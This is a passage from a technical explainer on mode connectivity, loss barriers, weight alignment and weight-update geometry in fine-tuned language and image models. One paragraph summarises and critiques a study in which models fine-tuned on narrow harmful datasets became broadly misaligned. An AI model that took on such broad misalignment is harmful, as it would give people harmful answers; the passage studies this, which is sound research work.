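Juneja and colleagues tested this conclusion on text. BERT has no built-in way to label a sentence, so fine-tuning adds a small new layer, the classification head, whose weights start at random values. The runs in the main experiments differed only in the random seed, which set these initial weights and the order of the training data.

The first task was MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on it by using shortcuts, which can be detected with a diagnostic set called HANS. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model that predicts entailment whenever the words match will get this wrong. Other HANS examples test for models that treat any grammatical unit of the first sentence as implied by it. "If the train was late, Anna missed the meeting"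 doesn't imply "The train was late".

The team took the five models that did best on the word-overlap examples and the five that did worst, and interpolated linearly between pairs of them. There was little or no loss barrier between models in the same group, but there were large barriers between models from different groups. These large barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, on which all the models performed about equally well.

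To sort the full set of 100 models, they needed a distance between each pair. They used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

$$\text{CG}(P,Q) = \max_{0 \le \beta \le \gamma \le 1} \text{barrier}\big(W_\beta, W_\gamma\big), \qquad W_\alpha = \alpha W_P + (1-\alpha) W_Q.$$

The convexity gap can detect ridges that the ordinary barrier misses. Suppose both ends have a loss of 0.50, and the loss falls to 0.30 a quarter of the way along, climbs back to 0.50 in the middle, falls to 0.30 again and returns to 0.50. The line crosses two valleys, and neither model is at the bottom of its valley. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, but the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.20, so the convexity gap is 0.20.

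The team then applied spectral clustering, which places the models in a low-dimensional space where pairs with a small gap lie close together, then divides them into groups. They did the same for two other tasks. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with scrambled word order. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and its diagnostic set comes from linguistics papers that the training data did not include.

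| Test | Larger cluster, mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| HANS word-overlap traps, accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, correlation with the true labels | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
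| CoLA diagnostic set, same measure | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

The two clusters of MNLI models differ by half a percentage point on ordinary examples but by about 20 points on examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. On the latter, all 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean.

Neither cluster is simply good or bad. Models in the larger cluster got only 30% of the word-overlap traps right, which is worse than guessing. Models that did well on the grammatical-unit traps tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while those in the larger cluster have learned some syntax, along with a shortcut that relies on it.

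The other tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the ordinary test separates the clusters more cleanly than the diagnostic set does, so the clusters may partly reflect how well each model learned the task. That is harder to judge because the same validation data was used to measure the gaps and score the models. On CoLA, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps. It did better than the rest on the diagnostic set and no better on the ordinary test, but one model is too few to establish a pattern.

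The gap may also be only a stand-in for the distance between the models' weights, since a longer line leaves more room for a barrier. Grouping the models by distance gave equally clear clusters and predicted HANS scores well. Juneja and colleagues argue against this explanation because the relation between distance and gap was different for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters, although they found no sharp division. They more firmly reject the sharpness of a model's minimum as an explanation, because it predicted HANS scores poorly.

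More training did not generally move models from one cluster to the other. Across three stages of fine-tuning on QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. This suggests that a model's eventual shortcut is often settled early in training. All the runs used a standard recipe of three passes through the data with a small learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger learning rate would move the central models out of their clusters.

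### Where the split comes from

The random classification head may be one cause of the gaps and clustering. Juneja and colleagues first trained the head alone, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then trained everything. Training only the head is a convex problem, so every run begins the second stage from about the same place. The gaps shrank considerably and the strong clustering disappeared, although one slight outlier remained. Different heads can't be the whole explanation, because the CoLA runs all began with the same head and still produced their outlier. Fine-tuning a chatbot to write text normally adds no new head, so the BERT result may overstate how much the seed matters for chatbots.

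The other possible cause is the amount of pretraining. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. When Juneja and colleagues compared RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, they found no clear clusters and much better scores than BERT's on the word-overlap traps. They suggest that longer pretraining may explain the difference.

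The barriers among the RoBERTa models were about as large as those among the BERT models, but they didn't divide the models into groups. The RoBERTa results therefore weaken the link between barriers and shortcuts, but they don't support the claim that enough pretraining puts every run in one basin.

Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, saved checkpoints during pretraining, and fine-tuned two copies of each on MNLI from different initialisations. Connectivity improved with pretraining, as the explanation predicts. But the drop in accuracy had already disappeared after 6,250 steps, about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT. If the amount of pretraining alone determined connectivity, BERT should have been connected too.

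The small number of pairs may account for some of this conflict. Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. In a set of 100 models with 12 in the minority cluster, a random pair has a 21% chance of including one model from each cluster. About half the time, none of three random pairs would do so, and if one did, averaging would shrink its drop to a third of its size. Their result is good evidence that most pairs are connected, but it doesn't rule out a minority cluster like BERT's.

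### When training changes only a few weights

Most of the experiments by Qin and colleagues used T5, another pretrained language model, and compared full fine-tuning with adapters. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen model, and these had about 2.4% as many trainable weights as the full model. Fully fine-tuned copies stayed connected whether the runs differed in data order or initialisation. Adapters were almost as well connected when only the data order changed, but performance dropped significantly between adapters with different initialisations.

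They suggest that training more weights may improve connectivity. Alternatively, the adapter runs may have had less in common at the start. In full fine-tuning, both copies began from the pretrained weights with some random noise added. The adapter weights were new, so the two runs shared no pretrained values for the weights they trained. A curved path of high performance did join the differently initialised adapters, so the failure was specific to the straight line.

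LoRA raises a related difficulty, because there are two ways to draw the line. One is to mix the products $BA$. The other is to mix the factors $B$ and $A$ separately, which at the halfway point gives

$$\tfrac12(B_P + B_Q)\cdot\tfrac12(A_P + A_Q) = \tfrac14\big(B_PA_P + B_QA_Q + B_PA_Q + B_QA_P\big).$$

Each update now has a quarter of its original strength instead of half, and two cross terms appear that belong to neither model. In the extreme case, $B_Q = -B_P$ and $A_Q = -A_P$. The two products are then equal, so P and Q are the same model, but the halfway mixture of their factors is zero, which gives the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Mixing the factors would therefore produce a barrier between two identical models, while mixing the products would not.

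### Models that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues planted a shortcut deliberately, whereas BERT's shortcuts arose by chance. They added a small box to each photograph in a set and placed it according to the object's class, so that a network could identify the object from the box's position. They trained one network on these images and another on the originals. They then tested both networks on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but a different photograph behind it. The first network relied on the box, while the second ignored it.

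These tests reflect the paper's definition of similarity, which counts two models as mechanistically similar if they maintain their performance under the same set of changes to the input. A model that relies on the box maintains its performance when the photograph changes, but not when the box moves.

No straight low-loss path joined the two networks, even after the team reordered the units of one to match the other. A curved path did:

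$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\, W_P + 2t(1-t)\, W_M + t^2\, W_Q,$$

where training adjusts the middle point $W_M$ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. The path stayed low only on the type of data used to find it. On the altered images, performance changed along the way, as it must when one end depends on the box and the other doesn't.

Those two networks were trained separately, which alone might explain the barrier between them. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the team took networks trained on boxed images and fine-tuned them on clean ones. With a small or medium learning rate, the new model was usually still linearly connected to the old one on boxed images, and it still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model stopped relying on the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates when the box had predicted the class perfectly.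 In that case the original network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to learn a new method during fine-tuning.

A test on clean images would not have revealed the model's remaining reliance on the box. In one comparison, the box had appeared in 60% of the training images, and the team then fine-tuned the model on 2,500 clean images. The resulting model scored 75.7% on images without a box, 98.4% with the box in the right place, and 23.6% with the box in a random place. When the team replaced the photograph but kept the box, the model still gave the answer that matched the box 83.4% of the time.

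Lubana and colleagues then used the barrier in training. They added one loss term that encouraged a barrier between the new model and the old one on boxed images, and another that pulled together the new model's internal representations of boxed and clean images of the same class. The score on clean images was 74.1%, almost the same as before, and the score with the box in a random place was 73.4%. When the photograph was swapped, the model agreed with the box only 8.75% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. In the same test on a harder dataset, with 100 classes and the box in 70% of images, the model agreed with the box 21.2% of the time with both terms and 88.9% without the barrier term. Pushing a model across a barrier can therefore help to change what it relies on, though this doesn't show that every barrier marks such a change.

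The mathematical results are narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Building on earlier work, Lubana and colleagues prove that some continuous low-loss path joins any two models that fit the data, provided that the network has enough spare units. They also prove a result about straight paths in a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. If two models fit the data perfectly but rely on features of different complexity, no straight low-loss path joins them, however one reorders their units. (Complexity here is the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes.)

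The converse claim, that two models must rely on different features if no straight path joins them, matters most for comparing models. The abstract presents this as demonstrated by the analysis, but the body of the paper labels it a conjecture. The theorem about the small network doesn't establish it, even for that network, because it shows only that a difference in features rules out a straight path. This leaves open whether two models that use the same features could also have a barrier between them.

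The conjecture is also hard to refute. Even if two models on opposite sides of a barrier respond alike to every change a researcher tries, they might differ on an untested one. RoBERTa's barriers, for example, didn't correspond to a clear division on HANS, but they could reflect some difference that HANS doesn't measure.

A straight path between two models doesn't imply that they use similar features, either. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a system of linear equations lie on a line of solutions, whatever features each one uses. Routes P and Q in the two-weight model are an example. The team considers such cases mainly theoretical for networks trained in the usual way, because training tends to pick up all equally simple features at once. That argument applies to two runs on the same data, but it is weaker when the routes use different data or train different weights,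 as P and Q do.

### Models fine-tuned on different data

Qin and colleagues split the MNLI training set in half and fine-tuned one copy of T5 on each half. The copies were well connected even though they shared no training examples, so the connection does not depend on both models memorising the same examples. Qin and colleagues then fine-tuned copies on different datasets for the same task, such as short film reviews and Yelp reviews for judging sentiment. Along the line from the first model to the second, performance on the first dataset fell almost steadily while performance on the second rose, and no mixture did worse than both ends.

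Two models fine-tuned on different tasks, MNLI and sentiment classification, each scored close to chance on the other's task. They are therefore disconnected on either task if performance must stay high along the whole line between them. But when the checkpoint had been pretrained for 60,000 steps, no part of the line was poor at both tasks, and the part that was good at both widened with more pretraining. This is encouraging for merging, which needs only one good point on the line.

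Two fine-tuned models can be connected even if one started from a checkpoint that had extra pretraining. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical papers, then fine-tuned the old and new versions to classify interactions between chemicals and proteins. Performance dropped only slightly at the midpoint between the two fine-tuned models, and more steps of extra pretraining made little difference. The models' attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, were also similar, at least in the examples they plotted.

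Models with emergent misalignment share a broad behaviour rather than skill at a task. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* compares models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on different narrow harmful datasets. Their weight updates had "relatively high" cosine similarities and overlapped in a small set of directions. Models interpolated between them also stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. The paper concludes that training on the different datasets moves the weights in the same directions.

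The cosines are better evidence for that conclusion than the mixtures are. In the tangent approximation, a halfway mixture's raw outputs are the average of the two models' raw outputs. If both models favour harmful answers to the same general questions, the average will too, even if the two updates have nothing in common. The mixtures would have been more informative if they had failed, because failure would have shown that the two models reach similar behaviour in incompatible ways. Some of the overlap could come from learning the format rather than the misalignment, so a useful control would compare each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data of the same form.

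### What an interpolation result can support

Whether two models are connected depends on the dataset used to measure the loss. On the straight line between BERT's two clusters, the MNLI loss has a peak but the HANS loss has no corresponding peak. Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stays almost constant but the HANS loss has a peak. A researcher who tested only one dataset on one path could therefore conclude either that the clusters are connected or that they are not.

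The results also depend on the metric. On lines between models in the word-overlap cluster, the HANS loss was markedly lower away from the ends, but accuracy was not consistently higher. A mixture can become less confident in its wrong answers without getting more answers right. Clusters based on the convexity gap had a correlation of −0.65 with scores on the word-overlap traps, even with only 256 examples per mixture, compared with −0.49 for clusters based on the ordinary barrier. Using 256 examples instead of 512 weakened the correlation but didn't move any model to a different cluster.

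Testing too few mixtures can hide a narrow ridge. The limit from negative curvature shows by how much. If the experimenter divides the line into $K$ equal steps, the same argument applies to each step, which is only $1/K$ as long. The true barrier can therefore exceed the highest sampled value by at most

$$\frac{\mu d^2}{8K^2}.$$

For the illustrative curvature of 10 and two runs that each moved 3.14 from the checkpoint in opposite directions, the limit for the whole line was 49. With ten steps, the barrier can be at most about 0.5 higher than the samples show, and with 25 steps at most about 0.08. Even modest sampling is therefore far more informative than the theoretical limit alone, as long as the curvature is not extreme. Noise can instead make the barrier look too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. A small barrier measured on a few hundred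 examples may therefore not be real.

If a barrier remains after these checks, the two models don't share a convex basin on that dataset, and some interpolations between them will do worse there than the weighted average of the two models' performance. The barrier is also a reason to suspect that the models behave differently on unusual inputs. Confirming this requires a test on which the models' likely strategies give different answers. HANS could separate BERT's clusters because its designers had already guessed which shortcuts a model might take.

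If there is no barrier, a researcher can mix the models with some confidence on that dataset, but needs the same kind of test before treating them as alike. Lubana's fine-tuned networks, for example, passed on clean images but still relied on the box. These limits also apply to interpolation between models trained by different methods, such as SFT and DPO, where the experimenter must also choose a metric fair to both.

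## Interpolation between models pretrained separately

A loss barrier between two separately pretrained models is weak evidence that they behave differently, because very different weights can compute the same function. Researchers therefore try to align the two sets of weights before measuring the loss on the line between them.

### One function, many sets of weights

Two models that behave identically can still have a loss barrier between them. For example, a network with one hidden unit and the output $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, trained on the single input $x = 1$ with target 1, has a squared error of $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss and give the same output on every input. Their midpoint, $(0,0)$, outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

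Flipping the sign of both weights in the second model doesn't change its function, but it turns $(-1,-1)$ into $(1,1)$, and the barrier disappears. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on every input. Alignment means applying symmetries to one or both models until their weights match as closely as possible. The barrier between the two LoRA adapters with opposite factors also came from a symmetry.

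In larger networks, the order of the hidden units matters more. Suppose two networks both compute $\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2)$. In one, the first hidden unit computes $\max(0,x_1)$ and the second computes $\max(0,x_2)$, while in the other the units are swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both hidden units the input $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and an output weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 on every input.

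Reordering the units of a layer with a permutation matrix $P$ changes nothing as long as the next layer undoes it:

$$W_\ell \to PW_\ell, \qquad b_\ell \to Pb_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1}P^\top,$$

where $b_\ell$ is the layer's bias, a set of constants added to its inputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units. Separate training runs have no reason to arrive at the same one. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint rarely have this problem, because, as Song and Zheng explain, each unit tends to keep the role it acquired in pretraining.

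### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have more symmetries than this. Their attention layers contain several heads, each of which determines how strongly every token draws on the others. Reordering the heads leaves the output unchanged. Within a head, the attention scores depend only on the product of a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, so any invertible matrix $M$ cancels out:

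$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

The sign flip is the case where $M = -1$. The head's value and output matrices have the same freedom.

The residual stream can also be rotated, provided that every matrix writing to it applies the rotation and every matrix reading from it reverses the rotation. This leaves the model's output exactly unchanged if the normalisation steps between layers only divide the stream by its overall size. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and applies trained scales, so researchers first move those operations into neighbouring matrices.

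Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, this removes most of the freedom between queries and keys. The rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so $M$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation. For a head with 64 dimensions, that leaves 64 free numbers in $M$ instead of 4,096. Heads can still be reordered, and the freedom between values and outputs remains.

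### Curved paths and reordered units

The first low-loss paths found between separately trained networks were bent or curved. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues connected image classifiers with chains of straight segments and with smooth curves. Draxler and colleagues started from a straight line and repeatedly added and adjusted points along it (recounted in Yao, Zhang and Tian, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026).

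A curved path can avoid the loss barrier only if the network has spare capacity. In the one-unit network, $w_1$ can't get from 1 to $-1$ without passing through 0, where the loss is 1, so even a curve has to cross the barrier. A second hidden unit makes it possible to keep the loss at zero along the whole path. The second unit gradually takes over the computation, $w_1$ changes sign while the first unit's output weight is 0, and the first unit then takes the computation back. A curved low-loss path between two models is therefore weak evidence that they work in the same way.

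Yao and colleagues built such paths between separately trained image generators, and between models that match images to captions. They moved one model's layers towards the other's, a few at a time, and retrained after each move to bring the loss back down. Because they trained the points along the way, the result shows that low-loss regions connect, but not that a simple mixture of the two original models would work.

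In 2021, Entezari and colleagues made the stronger conjecture that, for wide enough networks, reordering the units would remove the barrier on the straight line between most solutions that ordinary gradient descent finds. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three ways of matching units. One compares the units' activations on training data, and another learns the ordering that gives the midpoint of the line the lowest loss. The third, weight matching, uses no data and chooses the ordering that makes the two sets of weights most similar. Finding the best ordering is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so the algorithm improves the ordering one layer at a time. It takes seconds to minutes, and it worked about as well as matching activations.

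The team used these methods to find the first zero-barrier line between separately trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. But *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the Git Re-Basin results covered only networks that used layer normalisation and were 16 or 32 times wider than usual. *BUMP* reports that large barriers remain after alignment between ResNets of normal or double width.

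The restriction on normalisation was easier to remove. Even after alignment, the activations of a mixture can vary much less than those of the original networks. *REPAIR* (2022) rescales them to restore the original variation, which extended the results to networks with batch normalisation and networks without any normalisation. This correction goes beyond alignment because it changes the mixture itself.

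### Aligning pretrained language models

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended alignment beyond reordering and found low-loss linear paths between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied the approach to published language models with up to seven billion weights.

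The method first uses weight matching to fix the order of the heads and hidden units, then learns the rotation and scale of the residual stream and the matrices inside each head. At each learning step, it picks a random mixing proportion, measures the mixture's loss on a batch of Wikipedia text from WikiText, and adjusts the symmetries by gradient descent to reduce that loss. Every change preserves each original model's function.

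Earlier methods transformed only one model, whereas Li and Shen transform both. They prove that any alignment achieved this way can also be achieved by transforming one model. Transforming both does make good alignments easier to find, and for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, it lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

Each Pythia pair in the table has one model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and one trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

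| Pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two models | Worst mixture after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Two Hugging Face models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
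| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

Before alignment, the halfway mixture of the billion-weight Pythia models had a perplexity of about 1,760, which made it useless as a language model. Alignment removes most of that damage. The OLMo barrier is still large after alignment. Size alone can't explain this, because the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia pair has a barrier of only 0.18 after the same number of alignment steps. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation or the course of training may be responsible.

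### Models trained with different optimisers

The choice of optimiser can have a detectable effect on a model's weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on five datasets. The method of Theus and colleagues left straight-line barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 between models trained with the same optimiser. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced these barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

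A bent path also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. Validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points along the path. The weights' stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions, rose steadily from about 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. Two training routes can therefore produce clearly different weights that are still joined by a low-loss path.

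Zhang and colleagues also prove that different optimisers can favour solutions that no zero-loss path connects. Their example uses a network with two hidden units and a specially chosen dataset. AdamW tends to limit the largest individual weight, while Muon limits how much a matrix can stretch any input. In this example, the solutions that meet the AdamW limit lie in a different zero-loss region from those that meet the Muon limit, and any path between the two regions reaches a loss of at least 0.5. As in the one-unit network, the separation depends on a lack of spare units.

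### Better performance near the ends of the line

Some mixtures on the line between two aligned language models do better than both originals. For the billion-weight Pythia pair, perplexity falls from about 17.7 at each end to about 13 a tenth of the way in, then rises to 22.3 in the middle. The barrier of 0.23 is the rise from the ends to the middle. The convexity gap would instead be measured from the two low points, which gives about 0.53. For the 160-million-weight pair, whose barrier Li and Shen describe as near zero, the rise from the low points is about 0.58.

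*BUMP* reports a much smaller improvement in image classifiers. It examines 50 pairs of ResNets aligned by weight matching, at 25 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair. At 16 times the normal width, a mixture weighted 90% towards one model and 10% towards the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first model. The gain disappeared without alignment. It also disappeared when the team moved the first model towards a random point, or towards a copy of the second model with about half its weights reflected around the first model's values. The improvement therefore depends on moving towards another trained and aligned model.

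The peak doesn't make sparse sampling less reliable for detecting barriers, because it is a small rise in accuracy rather than a narrow spike in loss that widely spaced samples could miss. The earlier limit on how much the loss can rise between samples still applies. The peak matters more to a researcher who wants the best mixture or the convexity gap, because it can lie very close to one end of the path. At four times the normal width, the team placed it 5% of the way along, so sampling in steps of one tenth would miss it.

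The improvement in the Pythia models is probably too large to be the same effect. A simpler explanation is that the alignment procedure trained the mixtures on WikiText, while the original models had no such extra training.

### Can alignment create the connection it finds?

A learned alignment has many adjustable numbers that can fit its training text. In the billion-weight Pythia model, the rotation of the residual stream and the matrices inside the heads contain up to about 19 million of them. They can't change what either original model computes, and the measured perplexities at the ends of the line barely changed. But they change every mixture in between, and they are trained to make those mixtures predict WikiText well. A low barrier could therefore reflect this training as well as similarity between the original models.

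Li and Shen measured perplexity on held-out WikiText articles, which guards against memorisation but not against adaptation to that kind of text. Their tests on other tasks are more informative. On SciQ, a science question set, the original billion-weight model scored 83.9%, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On PIQA, a physical common sense test where guessing gives 50%, the same models scored 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. Alignment recovered much of the lost performance on SciQ but very little on PIQA. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap and suggest that more alignment training might narrow it.

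The evidence from image classifiers answers the objection better. Weight matching never uses the data or the loss, so it can't tune the mixtures to the task. Ainsworth and colleagues also aligned networks at different stages of training. Barriers remained early on and shrank as training progressed, even though the number of possible orderings stayed the same. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering connects. The success of reordering therefore depends on what training has produced.

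This control fails for large language models. Weight matching alone gave the billion-weight Pythia pair a barrier of 4.75, slightly higher than the 4.60 without alignment. Tran and colleagues also used a data-free method, extended to the symmetries inside attention heads. It reliably connected models that differed only in a retrained first attention layer. When they retrained every layer from new random weights, it connected the models only on small datasets and failed on ImageNet, WikiText-103 and two other large text datasets.

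A barrier that remains after alignment may mean only that the search missed a better alignment, so those failures don't show that the models are fundamentally different. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, or a general way to prove that an alignment is the best possible one.

A fairer baseline for the learned method would give the original models comparable training on WikiText before measuring the barrier. Testing the method on models known to solve a task differently would also help. Reordering passed such a test because it did not connect Lubana's box-reliant network to the one that ignored the box. If a learned alignment connected two language models that differed as clearly, a low barrier after alignment would be poor evidence that two models work in the same way.

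## Comparing the weight updates of different training methods

Training with two different loss functions on the same answers can move a model's weights in almost the same direction, while two runs with the same loss but different random seeds can move them in nearly perpendicular directions. A low cosine similarity between two weight updates is therefore weak evidence that two training methods found different solutions, unless the runs differ only in method.

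### What counts as a low cosine

Two random directions with $d$ entries have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude, or roughly 0.00003 for a billion entries. A cosine of 0.025 is small, but it is about 800 times the chance level.

The $1/\sqrt d$ baseline assumes that random updates spread evenly over all the entries. Training doesn't do this, so the true chance level is usually higher. Two updates that change only the same 10,000 entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 by chance, however large the model is. LoRA has a similar effect when two runs start from the same random $A$. If $A$ never changed, only the entries of $B$ would count towards $d$. For the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B at rank 32, $B$ has about ten million entries, compared with nearly a billion in the full matrices, so the chance level would rise to 0.0003. A cosine of 0.025 is still about 80 times that.

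The cosine ignores length, so researchers also report an update's norm, which is the distance the model moved. Many also report sparsity, the share of entries that changed by less than some threshold, often 0.00001. With a fixed threshold, sparsity partly depends on the update's length. If an update to four billion weights had normally distributed entries, about 47% of them would fall under 0.00001 in size for an update of length 1, and less than 1% for an update 87 times as long.

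Rank describes how many directions an update uses. The stable rank of a matrix is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions.) Singular values of 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.25, while two equal ones give 2.

Principal angles compare sets of directions. The columns of $U_P$ and $U_Q$ are the $k$ strongest output directions of each update, and the singular values of $U_P^\top U_Q$ are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles. The smallest angle shows how close the two sets come to sharing a direction, and the largest shows their worst mismatch. For two random sets of ten directions in 2,560 dimensions, the smallest angle is usually a little over 80° and the largest is close to 90°. A largest angle near 90° is therefore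 expected by chance, but a smallest angle well below 80° indicates some overlap.

### Several losses on the same solutions

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues varied the loss while keeping the data nearly constant. A larger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The team then trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B on these solutions, using LoRA on the attention matrices with the same initial $A$ and $B$ for every method. Plain SFT trained the model to imitate every solution, including the wrong ones.

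| Method | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with SFT | Smallest principal angle to SFT (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Copies only the correct ones | 0.977 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | Weights each one by its reward | 0.967 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each one by how its reward compares with the average for that problem | 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DFT | Copies all of them, but gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely | 0.572 | 26.7° |
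| DPO | Favours a chosen solution over a rejected one | 0.06 | 54.6° |

Dropping the wrong solutions, or weighting them differently, hardly changed the direction of the update. DFT changed it much more, although it uses no information about which solutions are correct. Nikolich and colleagues also report that 67% of offline GRPO's update is perpendicular to SFT's. This follows from the cosine of 0.74 between the two updates ($0.74^2 + 0.67^2 \approx 1$), so it isn't a separate finding. The 67% is a share of the update's length, and the perpendicular part accounts for about 45% of the squared length.

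The paper describes DPO's update as perpendicular to SFT's at every index in essentially every matrix. The largest principal angles are close to 90°, which supports this, but chance would also produce angles that large. The median smallest angle is 54.6°, far below the chance value, so the two updates share at least part of one output direction.

Ordinary GRPO is online, meaning the model writes its own solutions during training. The weight update from an online GRPO run had a cosine of 0.025 with the SFT update, compared with 0.74 for offline GRPO. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between SFT and the offline methods comes from training on the same fixed solutions. That is plausible, but the runs also differed in other ways. Online GRPO ran for 600 steps instead of 1,000, and the paper gives its learning rate as $10^{-6}$ in one passage and $10^{-5}$ in another,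 while SFT used $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Online methods can also produce updates in different directions from each other. The cosine between the updates from online GRPO and online DAPO, a closely related method, was −0.16.

The accuracy results make the low cosines less surprising. Before this training, the model solved 94.0% of the GSM8K maths problems. SFT lowered that to 87.6% and offline GRPO to 87.3%, while DPO and online GRPO left it at 94.2% and 93.7%. DPO and online GRPO also moved the weights about a tenth as far as SFT did. The near-zero cosines come from comparing methods that lowered the model's accuracy with methods that barely changed it. They are therefore weak evidence about whether two routes to the same behaviour make the same change to the weights.

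*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found a similar contrast when it trained models to be more or less repetitive and sycophantic. It measured how far training rotated a subspace associated with each behaviour. DPO from the base model rotated the subspace by 7.6° on average, compared with 25.1° for SFT. Running DPO after SFT didn't return the subspace to its original position.

### The seed can matter more than the loss

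The high cosines are also confounded, because every run in the comparison started from the same random $A$. Nikolich and colleagues checked this by repeating the training with a second seed and several learning rates. SFT and RFT had a cosine of 0.996 when they shared a seed. Two runs with the same loss but different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

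The reason is in how LoRA begins. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random values. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, a first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes only $B$, and the resulting update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

Suppose that $G$ has one dominant output direction $u$ and one dominant input direction $v$, so that $G = g\,uv^\top$. The update's output direction is then $u$ for any $A$, but its input direction is $A^\top A v$, which is roughly the part of $v$ that lies in the span of $A$'s random rows. For two independent choices of $A$, the expected cosine between these input directions is about $r/n_{\text{in}}$, or roughly 0.01 for rank 32 and 2,560 inputs.

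The measurements fit this account. Across seeds, the strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. Agreement between the input directions rose with the learning rate, as expected if larger steps let training turn $A$ towards the direction the data favour. The loss had no barrier on the line between the two runs and was only 0.004 higher at the halfway point. Nikolich and colleagues call the two runs the same solution. The missing barrier alone would be weak support for this claim, but the matching output directions make it more convincing.

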